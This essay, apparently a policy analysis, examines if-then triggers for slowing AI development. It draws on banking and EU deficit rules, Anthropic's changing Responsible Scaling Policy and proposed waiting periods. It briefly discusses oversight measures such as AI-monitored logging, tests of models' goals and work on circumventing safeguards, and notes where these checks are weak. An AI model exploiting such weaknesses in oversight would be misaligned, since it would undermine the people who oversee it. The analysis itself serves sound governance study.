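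This history can also support the opposite conclusion, because nobody had committed in advance to a response to those milestones, and it shows what happens without such a commitment. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, for example when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Such a trigger obliges people to reconsider their plans but leaves the decision open. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the trigger saves little time in a real one because people still have to decide what to do.

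A sharp threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. Euro countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP. The economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found that the limit made both large deficits and surpluses rarer, and left more governments close to 3%.

### What two older triggers did

A complete trigger specifies six things:

- what observers measure
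- the threshold
- who certifies that the measure has crossed it
- the response
- who can override the response, and how visibly
- when the rule expires

Economic policy offers two well-documented cases, one advisory and one legally binding.

In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, published a guide to the countercyclical buffer. This is extra capital that banks build up in a boom to absorb losses in a bust. The guide uses the credit gap, the number of percentage points by which the ratio of credit to GDP exceeds its long-run trend. For a gap g between 2 and 10,

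buffer = 2.5% × (g − 2)/8

of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A gap of 6 implies a buffer of 1.25%. Below 2 the guide gives zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5%. One more point of credit gap adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the buffer, so there is little to gain from holding the figure just under a line.

National regulators decide whether to follow the guide, and they have departed from it in both directions. Hong Kong followed it when it raised its buffer to 2.5% in 2019. China's credit gap was about 30 in 2016, three times the level at which the guide sets the maximum buffer, yet its banks had no countercyclical buffer requirement. Britain raised its buffer to 1% in 2018 although its gap was far below zero, and Denmark, Ireland and Lithuania also introduced buffers when the guide indicated none. These cases are not representative, since many other countries had a gap below 2 and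 complied by doing nothing.

Some departures from the formula were wise. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP and a slump cuts GDP by 10%. The ratio rises to 167% with no new lending. If the trend hardly moves, the gap grows by almost 17 points, and under the formula banks would have to build up capital during a recession. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, Britain cut its buffer to zero instead. The Basel Committee had anticipated such cases and told regulators to use their judgment. Who makes the decision also matters. Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang found that countries were more likely to use the buffer if they had a financial stability committee with strong powers and few member agencies.

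The European Union's deficit rules were formally stricter, since euro countries that persistently broke the 3% limit faced fines. In November 2003 France and Germany were over the limit, and the finance ministers declined to take the next step towards penalties. Governments loosened the rules in 2005. In 2011 they reversed the default, so that a proposed fine would take effect unless a large majority of ministers rejected it. In 2016 the European Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, and the ministers agreed. No euro country paid a fine for an excessive deficit in the currency's first 25 years, though Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018 were fined for misreported regional figures.

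The European ministers in 2003 had to act to start a penalty, but a 2011 law in the United States set one that would begin unless politicians acted to prevent it. The law would cut federal spending automatically if a congressional committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, and $85 billion of cuts began in March 2013. Few legislators wanted the cuts, but stopping them required the House, the Senate and the president to agree. That December, all three agreed to soften later cuts.

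### AI companies' if-then commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what the company would do if its models reached certain capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the EU. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's central promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

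At least one of these commitments worked much as intended. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it introduced the stricter safeguards its policy required. But the company could still release the model, so this response was far less of a burden than a pause would have been.

Anthropic had already changed other parts of the policy in October 2024. It replaced a threshold for autonomous capabilities, which had automatically required stronger safeguards, with a checkpoint that required further evaluation. It also lengthened the interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made staff prioritize frequency.

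Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the unilateral commitment to pause. It argues that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member contrasted the new flexibility with tying the company "to the mast".

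Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered this a broken promise, and that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but the company could just as well have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. The sequence fits Kydland and Prescott's account, since Anthropic made the promise when it was easy to keep and withdrew it before it could become hard.

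Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors' models and safety measures. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained, provided there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if its safety measures fall short of its competitors', provided there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the danger. Neither commitment applies when several developers have similarly capable models and one of them is careless, which is the case that most worries people. If each of four competitors independently had a 70% chance of having strong measures, the chance that all four had them would be only 24%.

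Anthropic now sets public goals, which it grades openly but does not treat as hard commitments. It met one goal, on finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's independent trust. Anthropic must publish each new version and record what changed, so overrides are visible. They are also frequent, since Anthropic lists four further versions between February and July 2026.

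### Meeting the threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In February, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one would have met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the version in force in November, under which Anthropic meets the threshold by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of progress. The doubling is measured against both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

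In a stock market filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Acting on expectations also avoids waiting for benchmark results, which reveal an acceleration in research only after it has happened. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had recognized a past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a private forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

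The policy's response calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development with AI systems looking for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of the models' goals, and reports that outsiders review. These measures could well make accelerated research safer, but they do not include a slowdown, so they do not give anyone more time.

Twenty days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three steps that the policy had not prescribed. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company is delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release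 of new advanced models.

This was more than some readers of Anthropic's October filing had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had taken the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Others thought the steps were far too small. For example, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer inadequate.

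### Slowdowns with and without conditions

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable but wants a law to slow it. The law would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days on all frontier companies, and an agency could extend that period. The government could also use a defined administrative process to block models that posed an unacceptable risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, has estimated what such measures would achieve.

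| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one main training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | A rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability | About a year |

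The first three estimates are medians of very wide ranges from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The waiting periods would have to apply throughout the period of rapid progress. The fourth estimate comes from Dean and Larsen. All four estimates rest on the group's own assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so the order of the rows is more trustworthy than the numbers. The first estimate is low because researchers keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold. Lifland calls these unused improvements a "software overhang", which could produce a sudden jump when training resumes.

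Dean and Larsen's cap applies whatever the indicators show. The government's power to block a model is conditional, since officials would use it only after finding an unacceptable risk. A stricter conditional scheme would halt development whenever outside auditors rejected a company's argument that its model was safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make such an argument convincingly for a dangerous model. The auditors would be relying on contestable judgments under heavy pressure to approve, and they might act too late.

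These objections favour an unconditional limit while the measurements are poor, but such a limit restricts companies needlessly in every month when there is no danger. It also needs verified reports of how companies use their compute, which Lifland considers necessary for almost any slowdown. A collective pause would need even more cooperation. Fudan University describes an Anthropic initiative under which laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to verification, and which would be viable only if both the United States and China took part. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that policymakers will hastily adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a good one beforehand.

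### A trigger for a failed drill

A trigger for a public service can be much simpler. For example, a benefits office might use AI to process 10,000 claims a day, 1,000 of them urgent.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of urgent claims that staff complete correctly and on time without AI, in an unannounced two-day drill each quarter |
| Threshold | Below 90%, confirmed by a second drill within 30 days |
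| Who certifies | The national audit office, which reports to parliament |
| Response | The office may not automate any more work until it passes two drills in a row, and money set aside in advance pays for training |
| Override | The minister may suspend the halt once, for 60 days, by publishing the results and the reasons the same day; only parliament can extend this |
| Expiry | After three years, together with the office's permission to automate |

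The response leaves the existing system running, so claimants still get their money and a false alarm causes only some delay. The second drill makes false alarms rarer. If a well-prepared office has a 10% chance of failing any drill through bad luck, a rule based on single drills would halt it in 34% of years. Requiring a second failure cuts that to 4%. An office that fails 80% of its drills would still have a 98% chance of being halted within a year.

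Managers might reclassify urgent claims as routine to improve their results, so the law should define urgency. They might also hire extra people just to pass. That would do little harm, because those people are the fallback capacity the rule is meant to protect.

If the trigger has an expiry date, the permission to automate should expire on the same day. Otherwise, anyone who wanted faster automation could get it by blocking the trigger's renewal.

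### If the enforcer is losing power

The audit office can enforce this rule only while ministers respect it. A trigger meant to protect courts or elections has a worse problem, because the decline it should detect also weakens whoever has to respond. Suppose five independent bodies can each stop a ruler, and each one that still functions has a 50% chance of doing so. A trigger that fires when the first body is lost leaves four, with a 94% chance that at least one acts. If it fires when only one remains, the chance is 50%. The threshold therefore has to be early enough that the enforcer is still strong, even though this means more false alarms.

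Defaults help here too. If a surveillance programme's funding expires each year, the programme stops unless parliament renews it, even if the courts have lost the influence to stop it themselves. A ruler who controls parliament can get the funding renewed, or ignore the law and spend the money anyway, though openly ignoring the law would itself be a warning.

Outside enforcers can still act when domestic ones have been weakened, provided the government under scrutiny has no allies with a veto. The EU can suspend a member state's voting rights for undermining democracy, but this needs the unanimous agreement of the other members, so for years Hungary and Poland could each veto action against the other. Freezing EU funds needed only a qualified majority, and in December 2022 the member states withheld about €6.3 billion from Hungary.

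Anthropic's threshold has no comparable enforcer. The company decides when it has met the threshold and what to do about it, and its board can change the rule. The board consults a trust, but this is a weak safeguard if, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. A government could certify whether the threshold had been met, but it would depend on the company for most of the evidence. If it also relied on the company's models for national defence, it would have a reason to let the threshold be crossed without a response.
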